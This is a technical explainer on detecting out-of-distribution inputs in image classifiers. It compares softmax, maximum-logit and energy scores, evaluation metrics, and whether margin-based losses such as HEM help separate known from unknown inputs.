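# Large-margin training and output-space separation for detecting unknown inputs in deep networks

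## How a classifier can flag an input it was not trained for

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For images, it is now usually a deep neural network. Engineers choose the classes when they label the training images, and the network has no output for anything else. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without an extra check, the classifier labels the face as one of its dishes. In a driving or medical system, the same kind of mistake can do serious harm. Detecting such inputs, so that the system can reject them or hand them to a person, is called open-set recognition or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

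The classes a classifier was trained to recognize are the known classes, and an input that belongs to none of them is an unknown input. Most detectors reduce the network's response to each input to a single number, called a detection score. A high score suggests that the input belongs to a known class, and the detector flags inputs that score below a threshold.

### From an image to a set of probabilities

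Take a network with three known classes, husky, malamute and tabby cat, and give it a photograph of a husky. Nearly all of its layers serve to turn the pixels into a vector h of d numbers, the penultimate features. In ResNet-18, a fairly small network common in this research, d is 512. The last layer is linear. It multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row per known class, and adds a vector b:

z = Wh + b

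The entries of z are the logits, one per known class. A logit is large when h is long and points in much the same direction as that class's row of W. Suppose the husky photograph produces logits of 9 for husky, 4 for malamute and 2 for tabby. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)]

where C is the number of known classes. Here the result is 0.992 for husky, 0.007 for malamute and 0.001 for tabby.

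Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For this photograph the loss is 0.008. If the label had been "malamute", the loss would have been 5.01, and training would have shifted the weights to raise the malamute logit relative to the others.

Two properties of the softmax matter for unknown inputs. First, its denominator sums over the known classes only, so their probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. The largest is therefore at least 1/C, and no probability is left for "none of these". Second, the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a photograph of a fox produces logits of 5, 0 and −2, each is 4 lower than for the husky, but the three probabilities are the same. The loss does not correct this because it has no term for foxes.

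### Three scores from the same logits

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. It requires no retraining and is still the baseline for other methods. The husky's score is 0.992.

The maximum logit is the largest entry of z, here 9, without the softmax applied. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argued for using it because large classifiers have many classes that look alike. A husky that could pass for a malamute may get a high logit for both. The softmax then splits the probability between the two, and the maximum probability drops to about a half, although the animal is familiar and only its breed is in doubt.

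Energy uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which makes it low for known inputs. Flipping the sign gives a score that points the same way as the other two:

energy score = log [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)]

For the husky this is 9.01. The table sets the three scores side by side for three images.

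| Image | Logits (husky, malamute, tabby) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 9, 4, 2 | 0.992 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Husky that could pass for a malamute | 8, 8, 1 | 0.500 | 8 | 8.69 |
| Fox (unknown) | 5, 0, −2 | 0.992 | 5 | 5.01 |

These logits are invented to expose a weakness of the softmax, but real pairs like them exist. Liu and colleagues ran two images through a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. Their maximum softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, too close to tell the images apart, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

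A short identity connects the three. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

log (maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score

so the softmax score is a difference between two quantities that both tend to be higher for known inputs, and much of the useful signal cancels. The energy score itself always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log C. When one logit dominates, the two are practically the same number, as the first and third rows of the table show.

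Energy is not always the best choice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the three scores on several networks and found that the softmax score worked best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer. *TriScore* (2026) describes one way energy can go wrong. Some classes receive larger logits than others regardless of the image, and the sum mixes this bias with information about the input. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit, measured on known data, before computing the energy.

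The theoretical argument for the energy score also has a gap. The cross-entropy loss equals the energy score minus the correct class's logit, and Liu and colleagues argue from the loss's gradient that training pushes known inputs towards low energy, meaning a high score. But adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy without changing the loss, so the loss alone does not determine the level of the energy. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) offers a more concrete explanation for the success of both energy and the maximum logit. Known images tend to produce longer feature vectors than unknown ones, and both scores are sensitive to that length.

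### AUROC and FPR95

Papers mostly report two measures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. In the table above, the maximum logit ranks both huskies above the fox, so its AUROC is 100%. The softmax score ties the clear husky with the fox and ranks the ambiguous husky below the fox. A tie counts as half, so the softmax score's AUROC is 25%, which is below chance.

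AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so a detector can work fairly well even when the network is very confident about unknown inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its maximum probability averaged 91%. The AUROC for telling the noise from real digits was still 90%, because most real digits scored even higher.

FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. The name is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", with "known" as the positive class. Some papers use the opposite convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, treats unknown inputs as positive and uses high scores to mean "unknown". Reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR95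 becomes the share of known inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones. FPR95 values are therefore directly comparable only between papers that use the same convention.

One score can do better on FPR95 while another does better on AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, Liu and colleagues cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% by replacing the softmax score with energy, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. On average over their six sets of unknown images, FPR95 fell by 18 points and AUROC rose by one.

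### Which inputs count as unknown

An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, meaning it belongs to a new class, or through covariate shift, meaning the conditions have changed, for example through noise, blur or a different camera. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, imagine a classifier trained on dogs and cats. A fox is a semantic shift, however much it resembles a dog. If the training images showed dogs on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is only a covariate shift. The usual aim, according to *COOkeD* (2025), is to detect only semantic shift, since the classifier should still classify images with covariate shift correctly.

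Existing detectors make this distinction poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the same classes and counted them as known. AUROC on the harder unknown inputs fell by more than 10% for most methods. After someone installs a new camera, a detector might therefore flag many blurry photographs of dogs, even though the classifier was trained on dogs. Such flags are acceptable, or even wanted, in some settings. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where a cautious system may be right to refuse anything that departs from its training data.

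Unknown inputs also differ in difficulty. Near unknowns resemble the known classes and far unknowns plainly differ from them. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet-1K, whose classes are too varied for such a division, they sorted the test sets by how hard detectors found them. A lower figure for near unknowns on ImageNet is thus partly true by construction, and only the comparison between methods within a column carries much information. Their AUROC figures for the three scores, in per cent, all come from networks with ordinary cross-entropy training:

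| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the differences between formulas are about as large as the variation between training runs. With a thousand classes, the maximum logit and the energy score both gain about four points on far unknowns, which fits the argument about look-alike classes. On near unknowns, the choice of formula hardly matters.

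Near unknowns remain hard for much stronger networks too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling effort had left without a class, and kept 655 whose true class is definitely outside the list. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detection scores on each of eight supervised networks, and the best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%. They also tested models that match images with text, but no combination had an FPR95 below 51%, so every system accepted more than half of these images as known at the usual threshold.

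Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mostly in how researchers test them. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, such as training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. This keeps camera and style constant, so it tests something close to pure semantic shift, but usually on a small scale. OOD researchers treat a whole dataset as known and take the unknown images from other datasets. Yang and colleagues also note that open-set researchers discourage the use of extra training data, while OOD researchers often train on example outliers, and that OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks, such as classifying images that have several labels at once.

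The distinction between out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and open-set recognition matters little for someone building a detector. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on both. With standard training, for example, the maximum logit had a higher average AUROC than the softmax score on both the OOD tests (94.4% versus 93.4%) and the open-set tests (90.3% versus 88.9%).

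### What a flag is worth when unknown inputs are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unknown inputs are, but their frequency matters a great deal in use. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unknown. Its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, and its FPR95 is 40%, which is respectable by the standards above. The system would then flag 555 inputs as unknown, and 495 of them would be known.

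| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Unknown inputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All inputs | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flagged inputs, or about 11%, are unknown. If half of the 10,000 inputs were unknown, the same detector would flag 3,000 unknown inputs and 250 known ones, so 92% of its flags would be right. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, criticise an earlier benchmark for testing with known and unknown data in equal proportion.

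A better score alone can't fix this. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would flag the same 495 known inputs along with all 100 unknown ones, so 17% of its flags would be right. The false alarms come from the convention of setting the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs. That convention suits benchmarks, but a working system needs a threshold that reflects how much harm its false alarms and missed unknown inputs do. With the current score, flagging still lowers the share of unknown inputs among those accepted from 1% to about 0.4%.

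### Changing the network instead of the formula

All three scores are computed from the logits of a network trained only to classify known classes. The benchmark figures suggest that combining those logits differently does little to help detect unknown inputs that resemble the known classes. Two other ideas focus on the features behind the logits and the training that produces those features.

One way to help a classifier flag unknown inputs is to train it with a margin. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps rewarding any increase in confidence after an image is on the right side of a boundary. A margin loss explicitly requires a set gap, for example that the correct logit exceed every other by a set amount, or that the feature vector be closer in angle to its own class direction than to any other by a set amount. This is meant to make each known class a compact cluster far from the rest, so that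 if a classifier trained on huskies and cats is given a fox, the fox lands in the gap between them. The loss has no term for unknown classes such as foxes, so experiments are needed to check whether they do land there.

The other idea is to use the space that the known classes leave empty. The average feature vectors of ten classes, measured from their common centre, span at most nine dimensions. In a 512-dimensional feature space, that leaves 503 unused, and most variation there has no effect on the ten logits. An unknown input might have an unusually large component in those dimensions, provided that training has not shrunk all features there to near zero. The designer can also reserve space in advance, by choosing where the known classes go or by adding outputs that no known class occupies.

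## Why a wider margin might expose unknown inputs, and where the argument is incomplete

The last layer produces low scores for feature vectors near the origin and for those midway between two class directions. If the feature vector h is close to zero and the biases are zero, the softmax probabilities are all close to 1/C, the maximum logit is close to 0 and the energy score is close to log C. Midway between two class directions, the two logits tie, so the maximum softmax probability is at most a half if no third class has a larger logit. The argument for margins is that unknown inputs tend to land in these two regions, while training with a margin drives known inputs away from them, which separates the scores of the two groups.

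The part about known inputs is mostly arithmetic. Suppose training succeeds in making the correct logit exceed every other by at least m. The probability of the correct class is then at least

1 / [1 + (C − 1)e^(−m)]

which for three classes and m = 5 is 0.987. The same requirement keeps h away from the origin. Without biases, the gap between the logits of classes y and k is (w_y − w_k)·h, where w_y and w_k are their rows of W. That product cannot exceed the length of w_y − w_k times the length of h, so h must be at least m divided by the length of w_y − w_k. The network can also meet the requirement by making W larger and leaving the features where they are, which is why many margin losses fix the lengths of the weights or measure the margin as an angle.

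The rest of the argument depends on inputs that the loss never sees.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Training inputs clear the margin | The loss penalises those that do not |
| New inputs from known classes clear it too | Generalisation, which engineers can check on held-out known data |
| Unknown inputs land near the origin or between classes | Observations on test sets, with exceptions |
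| Unknown inputs stay there while known inputs move away | Nothing in the loss |
| The scores of the two groups separate | Follows if all the other steps hold |

Decent evidence supports the third step. Wang and colleagues found that known images tend to produce longer feature vectors than unknown ones, and plots of small image classifiers' features often show the known classes in separate clusters with unknown images bunched in the middle. But near unknowns often break the pattern. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence.

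The fourth step is the least secure, because the same weights process known and unknown inputs. A fox has much the same ears, snout and fur as a husky. If training strengthens the network's response to those features so that huskies clear a wider margin, the fox's husky logit will probably rise as well. In the extreme case, training could double every feature vector. Known inputs would then clear twice the margin, but without biases the maximum logit would rank all inputs as before.

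### How AUROC can fall when every known score rises

AUROC is the share of known–unknown pairs that a score ranks the right way round. When a new score replaces an old one, some wrong pairs become right (corrected) and some right pairs become wrong (spoiled). The other pairs contribute the same amount before and after. Leaving ties aside,

change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled

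Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove this for methods that adjust the features of a fixed classifier, but the counting holds for any two scores on the same inputs, including scores from two separately trained networks, one with a margin and one without.

Suppose three known inputs score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 under ordinary training, and three unknown inputs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.65. After training with a margin, the known inputs score 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and the unknown inputs score 0.4, 0.92 and 0.97.

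| | Unknown: 0.3 → 0.4 | Unknown: 0.5 → 0.92 | Unknown: 0.65 → 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 0.6 → 0.9 | Right both times | Spoiled | Wrong both times |
| Known: 0.7 → 0.95 | Right both times | Right both times | Spoiled |
| Known: 0.9 → 0.99 | Right both times | Right both times | Right both times |

Every known score has risen, but AUROC has fallen from 8/9 to 6/9 because the change put two more known-unknown pairs in the wrong order and corrected none. A wider gap between the two groups' average scores does not guarantee a higher AUROC either. If the lowest unknown score had dropped from 0.3 to 0.05 instead of rising to 0.4, the gap would have grown from 0.25 to 0.30, but AUROC would still have fallen to 6/9.

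Wang and Xiao observed this effect with real images. Their method scales an image's feature vector to unit length and moves it towards stored training features of the known classes. The detection score is the highest similarity to any class along the way, so the movement cannot lower any input's score. They tuned one version on ImageNet-1K, where it raised AUROC on held-out images from 71.8% to 72.9%. With the same settings, AUROC fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 0.6 on ImageNet-200. Spoiled pairs outnumbered corrected ones in all nine runs on those three datasets. The leading class stayed the same along all 20,205 paths they checked, so the losses did not come from images drifting to a different class.

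A very small change in scores can only swap the order of pairs that were nearly tied. Wang and Xiao prove that, under some smoothness conditions, the relative movement of those pairs determines whether AUROC rises or falls. They checked this with a separate, deliberately small adjustment. The average movement among the closest 5% of pairs had the same sign as the AUROC change in 14 of 15 runs, while the average over all pairs had the wrong sign on all three datasets they transferred the method to. The average AUROC changes were about 0.2 points or less, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than for a tuning rule.

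They also prove that any change in how inputs are ranked can make detection worse for some kinds of unknown input. Suppose the old score ranks input x above input y and the new score reverses them. If all the known data are copies of x and all the unknown data are copies of y, AUROC drops from 100% to 0%. The proof depends only on the two scores, so it also applies to margin training. A margin loss can improve detection on particular data, but if it changes the ranking, it can't be guaranteed to work for all unknown inputs. If it leaves the ranking unchanged, AUROC stays the same.

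### A gap between classes leaves most of the space open

A margin widens the space between known classes, but most of feature space lies elsewhere. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) made this objection to support vector machines (SVMs) in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. An SVM separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. In their illustration, a plane separates dogs from frogs and birds. The SVM classifies a raccoon far out on the dog side as a dog, however wide the gap is, because the dog region is a half-space with no outer limit.

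They call the space far from the training examples open space, and propose measuring the danger by volume inside a very large ball:

open-space risk = volume of open space labelled as the class / total volume labelled as the class

Suppose the training examples fit in a ball of radius r inside a larger ball of radius R, and the plane passes through their common centre. The risk is then 1 − (r/R)^d, which does not depend on the width of the margin. In 512 dimensions, the risk is 99.4% even if the outer ball is only 1% wider than the inner one.

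This figure is not an error rate, because real unknown inputs do not fill feature space evenly, and a network may map very few of them to the outer regions of that space. The objection does show that a maximum-margin plane does not by itself limit how far a known class extends.

Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the dogs, and accepts only the slab between them. At first, the planes just enclose the known examples of the class. The algorithm then moves them in steps, balancing training errors against the slab's thickness. As the surrounding ball grows, the slab's share of its volume approaches zero. But the slab still extends without limit along its planes, so a raccoon could land inside it far from any dog. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Set Support Vector Machines*, later proposed an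 SVM that limits the region it labels as known.

Scheirer and colleagues trained their 1-vs-set machine on photographs from Caltech 256 and drew the unknown test images from ImageNet. They compared classifiers by F-measure, which combines the share of accepted images that belong to the class with the share of the class's images that the classifier accepts. The 1-vs-set machine beat an ordinary linear SVM on all 25 classes where it did best, and its advantage over linear SVMs was statistically significant in all but one of their comparisons.

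OpenMax applies a similar limit to deep networks. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) say that it works on the "penultimate layer", by which they mean the layer immediately before the softmax. That layer has one output per class, and these outputs are the logits, not the penultimate features h.

OpenMax first averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which is often used to model extreme values, to each class's largest distances from that average. For a new image, this distribution converts the distance from a class's average into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax uses these probabilities to shrink the largest logits, with smaller cuts for lower-ranked classes, and sums the amounts removed to get the logit for a new "unknown" class. It rejects the image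 if "unknown" has the highest softmax probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The fox in the earlier table has logits of 5, 0 and −2. If its logit vector is far from that of the average husky, OpenMax might cut the husky logit from 5 to 2, which would make the "unknown" logit 3. The softmax over 2, 0, −2 and 3 then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.70 and husky 0.26, so OpenMax rejects an image that the ordinary softmax classified as a husky with probability 0.992.

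Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax controls open-space risk, but only when that risk is measured in logit space. Two images with the same logits get the same result, however much their penultimate features differ. Bendale and Boult also concede that the distance test may fail to reject an unknown shark or large fish because its logits are too similar to those of a known shark, so OpenMax also keeps a probability threshold.

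On the outputs of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, against 0.407 for the 1-vs-set machine. It also handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 test images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. The test images included 15,000 photographs from unused ImageNet classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks classify with near certainty. The gain therefore does not measure performance on natural unknown images alone.

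Both remedies get their limit from an added test of position or distance, not from the margin. A margin could still help such a test separate known from unknown images. If known images form tighter clusters, a smaller region is enough to accept 95% of them, and fewer unknown images may fall inside it. This again depends on the positions of unknown images not changing as the known clusters contract.

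### Confidence far from the training data

Networks can also become more confident as an input moves away from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

For any input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the on-off pattern stays the same, the network is one linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, and each one applies in a region with flat sides. If you multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the lead of the class with the highest rate over the others grows without limit. If three logits are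 0.3α, 0.2α and 0.1α, the leading class has a probability of 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The theorem holds for almost every direction under the weak condition that no two classes have the same linear function in a region. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax only delays the effect. The maximum logit has the same problem unless the leading rate is zero or negative. A margin does not help either, because it constrains the logits at the training inputs but not the rates far away.

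The theorem applies most directly to inputs without natural limits, such as some sensor readings, and is mainly a warning for images. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be infinitely far from the training data. On the benchmarks described earlier, far unknowns are also easier to detect than near ones.

Some classifiers avoid this problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that are centred on training examples and shrink towards zero with distance. Far from the data, all the logits therefore approach zero and all the probabilities approach 1/C. Hein and colleagues could not guarantee this for ReLU networks, so they changed the training instead. They filled half of each batch with noise images, searched near each one for the point where the network was most confident, and penalised the confidence there.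 Networks trained without the search were still highly confident on images close to the noise.

PreLoad, a method from Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, does come with a guarantee. It adds an output for unknown inputs whose logit depends on the squares of the features:

z_unknown = v·h² + b_unknown

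Here h² means each feature is squared separately, and every weight in v must be positive. Known logits grow in proportion to the features, while the unknown logit grows with their squares and eventually exceeds the known logits. For example, if the largest known logit along some direction is 3t and the unknown logit is 0.1t² − 5, the known logit is larger at t = 10 (30 versus 5) but smaller at t = 40 (120 versus 155).

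Rashid and colleagues prove that with this output, the probability of a known class can't approach 1 as an input moves infinitely far away, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, they also prove that the unknown output eventually becomes the largest along almost every direction. Networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, don't need this output because their logits stay within fixed bounds, although those bounds may still be wide enough to allow a probability of 0.999.

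The guarantee covers only inputs with very large features, but under the argument for margins, unknown inputs should lie near the origin. There, h² is close to zero, so the extra logit is close to its bias. PreLoad relies on training with outlier examples to handle such inputs.

### Missing features and new features

The familiarity hypothesis plausibly explains why unknown images tend to land near the origin, and it complicates the case for margins. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) credits the hypothesis to Dietterich and Guyer (2022). Under this hypothesis, detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on dogs and cats develops features that respond to things like muzzles and fur. A bicycle activates few of them, so its feature vector is short and all its logits are low, even if the network has no feature for wheels.

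They tested the idea on a network trained on eight kinds of object, with seven other kinds as unknowns. To find out which features depended on the object itself, they blurred the object and left the background alone. They then compared each unknown image's logit with the average for the class the network assigned. The image with the lowest maximum logit fell about 7.5 below that average, and features that normally respond to the object and count in the class's favour accounted for 6.2 of the shortfall. Across all 857 unknown images, the same type of feature explained nearly all the variation in the score.

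If the hypothesis is right, detectors of this kind will make predictable mistakes. A husky half hidden behind a fence lacks familiar features, so the detector may flag it. A photograph of a husky beside some unknown machine has all the usual husky features, so the detector may accept it and miss the machine. The hypothesis also explains the familiarity trap, since near unknowns share many features with known classes.

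*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* addresses this by adding a separate score for novel features to the familiarity score. An indirect signal can still be useful, however, because far unknowns lack familiar features, and a detector can exploit that without representing what is new about them. But a margin loss uses only known classes, so it does not directly encourage the network to create features for anything new. It may widen the difference between a fully visible husky and a bicycle but help little with a fox, or with a husky behind a fence.

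### Whether a classifier has the information to detect unknown inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither a classifier's outputs nor its features directly measure whether an input comes from outside the known classes. The outputs indicate which known class fits best, and the features indicate whether the input looks unusual to the network. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separate the two.

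To demonstrate the problem, they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs as unknown inputs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. They scored images by Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class average after adjusting for how much the features vary in each direction. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance.

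Li and colleagues then tested how much of the error a better score could remove. They trained a linear classifier on the features of networks trained on ImageNet-1K to separate known images from unknown ones, with both kinds labelled. No real detector has such labels, so they treat the remaining error as irreducible. More than 5% remained on a difficult set of new classes, even with a very large version of DINOv2 pre-trained on internet-scale data. This test bounds only linear detectors, and a curved boundary might separate some of the remaining images. It is still strong evidence that the features of many networks mix some known and unknown images.

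Part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues used the unknown test images to choose which directions of feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what the unknown inputs will be.

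Uncertainty about the class is also weak evidence that an input is unknown. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so a network is reasonably unsure which label to give them. Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of new classes and found an AUROC of only about 60%. A margin loss has a related difficulty with these images, because it trains the network to score one label well above the others even when two or more are correct.

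Adding a class for "anything else" works when its training examples resemble the unknown inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic in many applications, such as driving. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

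Their argument is less damaging as a case against classifiers in particular, because they find a similar flaw in models that estimate how probable an input is under the known data. In their example, known values come from a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is far more likely to be known. Its AUROC is about 85.5%, whereas treating larger values as more suspicious gives 92.1%. The better rule depends on where the unknown data lie, so any detector trained only on known data has to make some assumption about this. The argument for margins assumes that unknown inputs land near the origin or between the classes.

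How well that assumption holds depends on the features. AUROC figures of about 88% for near unknowns on CIFAR-10 are far above chance, so classifiers' features often carry useful information about inputs outside their classes. In the cat-and-dog experiment, they carry almost none. If a network gives cats and dogs the same features, a loss that pulls the cats into a tighter cluster pulls the dogs in with them. The loss may even remove details that would have told them apart, because variation within a class makes its cluster less compact. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, because the network then learns distinctions that the final task does not require. A margin is therefore more likely to help such a network than one trained from scratch on a few classes.

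## Choosing a loss that stops at a margin

The simplest way to train with a margin is to change only the loss. Cross-entropy keeps raising an image's correct logit however far ahead it already is. A hinge loss falls to zero once the logit margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, reaches a set value, and the image then stops changing the weights. This might help detect unknown inputs, because updates that raise the husky logit on images of huskies can also raise it on an image of a fox, a class the network wasn't trained on.

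### Why cross-entropy never stops

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's softmax probability. For the correct class's logit, the slope is the correct class's probability minus 1. Softmax probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, so these slopes are never zero. The husky photograph with logits of 9, 4 and 2 has a husky probability of 0.992, but training still pushes the husky logit up because the slope is −0.008.

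The network can lower the loss further without learning anything new about huskies. Doubling the three logits to 18, 8 and 4 leaves the label unchanged and cuts the loss from 0.008 to 0.00005. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove more generally that multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 keeps the predicted class and never lowers its probability. Once the network classifies most training images correctly, making the logit vectors longer is an easy way to reduce the loss.

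In a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) trained on CIFAR-10, the average length of the logit vector grew during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers, which the network had never seen. In the trained network, the average was 12.8 for known images and 10.9 for unknown ones.

The two lengths differ by only 17%, so under cross-entropy the house-number images moved nearly as far as the known images. The argument for margins depends on unknown inputs staying in place while known inputs move away.

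### The multi-class margin loss

The multi-class margin loss gives each wrong class k an error:

e_k = max(0, z_k − z_y + μ)

where z_y is the correct class's logit and μ is the required margin. The correct class's own error is zero. If the correct logit leads class k by μ or more, e_k is zero and so is its slope. Otherwise the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The loss for one image is the average over all C classes:

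multi-class margin loss = (e_1 + … + e_C) / C

and training averages again over the images in a batch. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer, after whom the loss is often named, counted only the largest error in their work on support vector machines. The averaged form is the one that Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, tested on deep networks.

Averaging the error over all images and classes weakens the gradient late in training, when most of the errors are zero. Suppose a network has 100 classes and 127 of the 128 images in a batch have cleared the margin. The last image falls short against a single rival class, with an error of 0.4. The average includes 12,799 zeros, so the loss is 0.4 divided by 12,800, or about 0.00003. The gradient for the rival class's logit, which still needs to come down, is 12,800 times smaller than it would be if the loss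 were that error alone. Learning practically stops while the image is still short of the margin and perhaps misclassified.

Summing the errors instead would give the last remaining error its full weight, but the loss would be very large at the start of training, when nearly every class produces an error, and it would grow with the number of classes. Either way, the loss is far larger at the start of training than at the end. Spratling and Schütt attribute the poor accuracy of deep networks trained with the multi-class margin loss to this imbalance.

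### High error margin loss

High error margin (HEM) loss is Spratling and Schütt's repair. It keeps the same errors and combines them differently:

1. Compute the error e_k for every wrong class.
2. Average the errors over all C classes, zeros included, and discard every error below that average.
3. Average the errors that remain. This is the image's loss.
4. Average the losses over the images in the batch whose loss is above zero.

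In the example with 12,799 zeros, HEM gives 0.4. Early in training, when many classes produce errors, step 2 focuses learning on the worst ones. Later, the average is close to zero, so step 2 removes little, and steps 3 and 4 keep the few remaining errors from being diluted. The program treats the average in step 2 as a fixed number when it computes slopes, so the network can't lower its loss by shifting the cut-off.

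Most of the benefit comes from ignoring the zeros. Spratling and Schütt trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with each change separately and together:

| Loss | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images |
|---|---|
| Multi-class margin | 70.13% |
| With errors below the average set to zero | 73.13% |
| With zeros left out of the average | 74.94% |
| Both changes (HEM) | 74.95% |

Discarding the smaller errors added 0.01 points of accuracy to a version that already ignored zeros, which is less than the variation of about 0.4 points between runs. On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes and so fewer zeros to dilute the errors, all four versions reached about 93.8%. The comparison covers only classification accuracy, so we can't tell from it which change matters for detecting unknown images.

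### The same logits under each loss

Spratling and Schütt illustrate the losses with made-up logits for a network with four classes and a margin of 0.5. The first class is the correct one.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Multi-class margin | HEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (right) | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0, −3.5 (wrong) | 0.98 | 0.15 (0.19) | 0.60 (0.77) |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 (wrong) | 1.74 | 0.63 (0.66) | 1.50 (0.88) |

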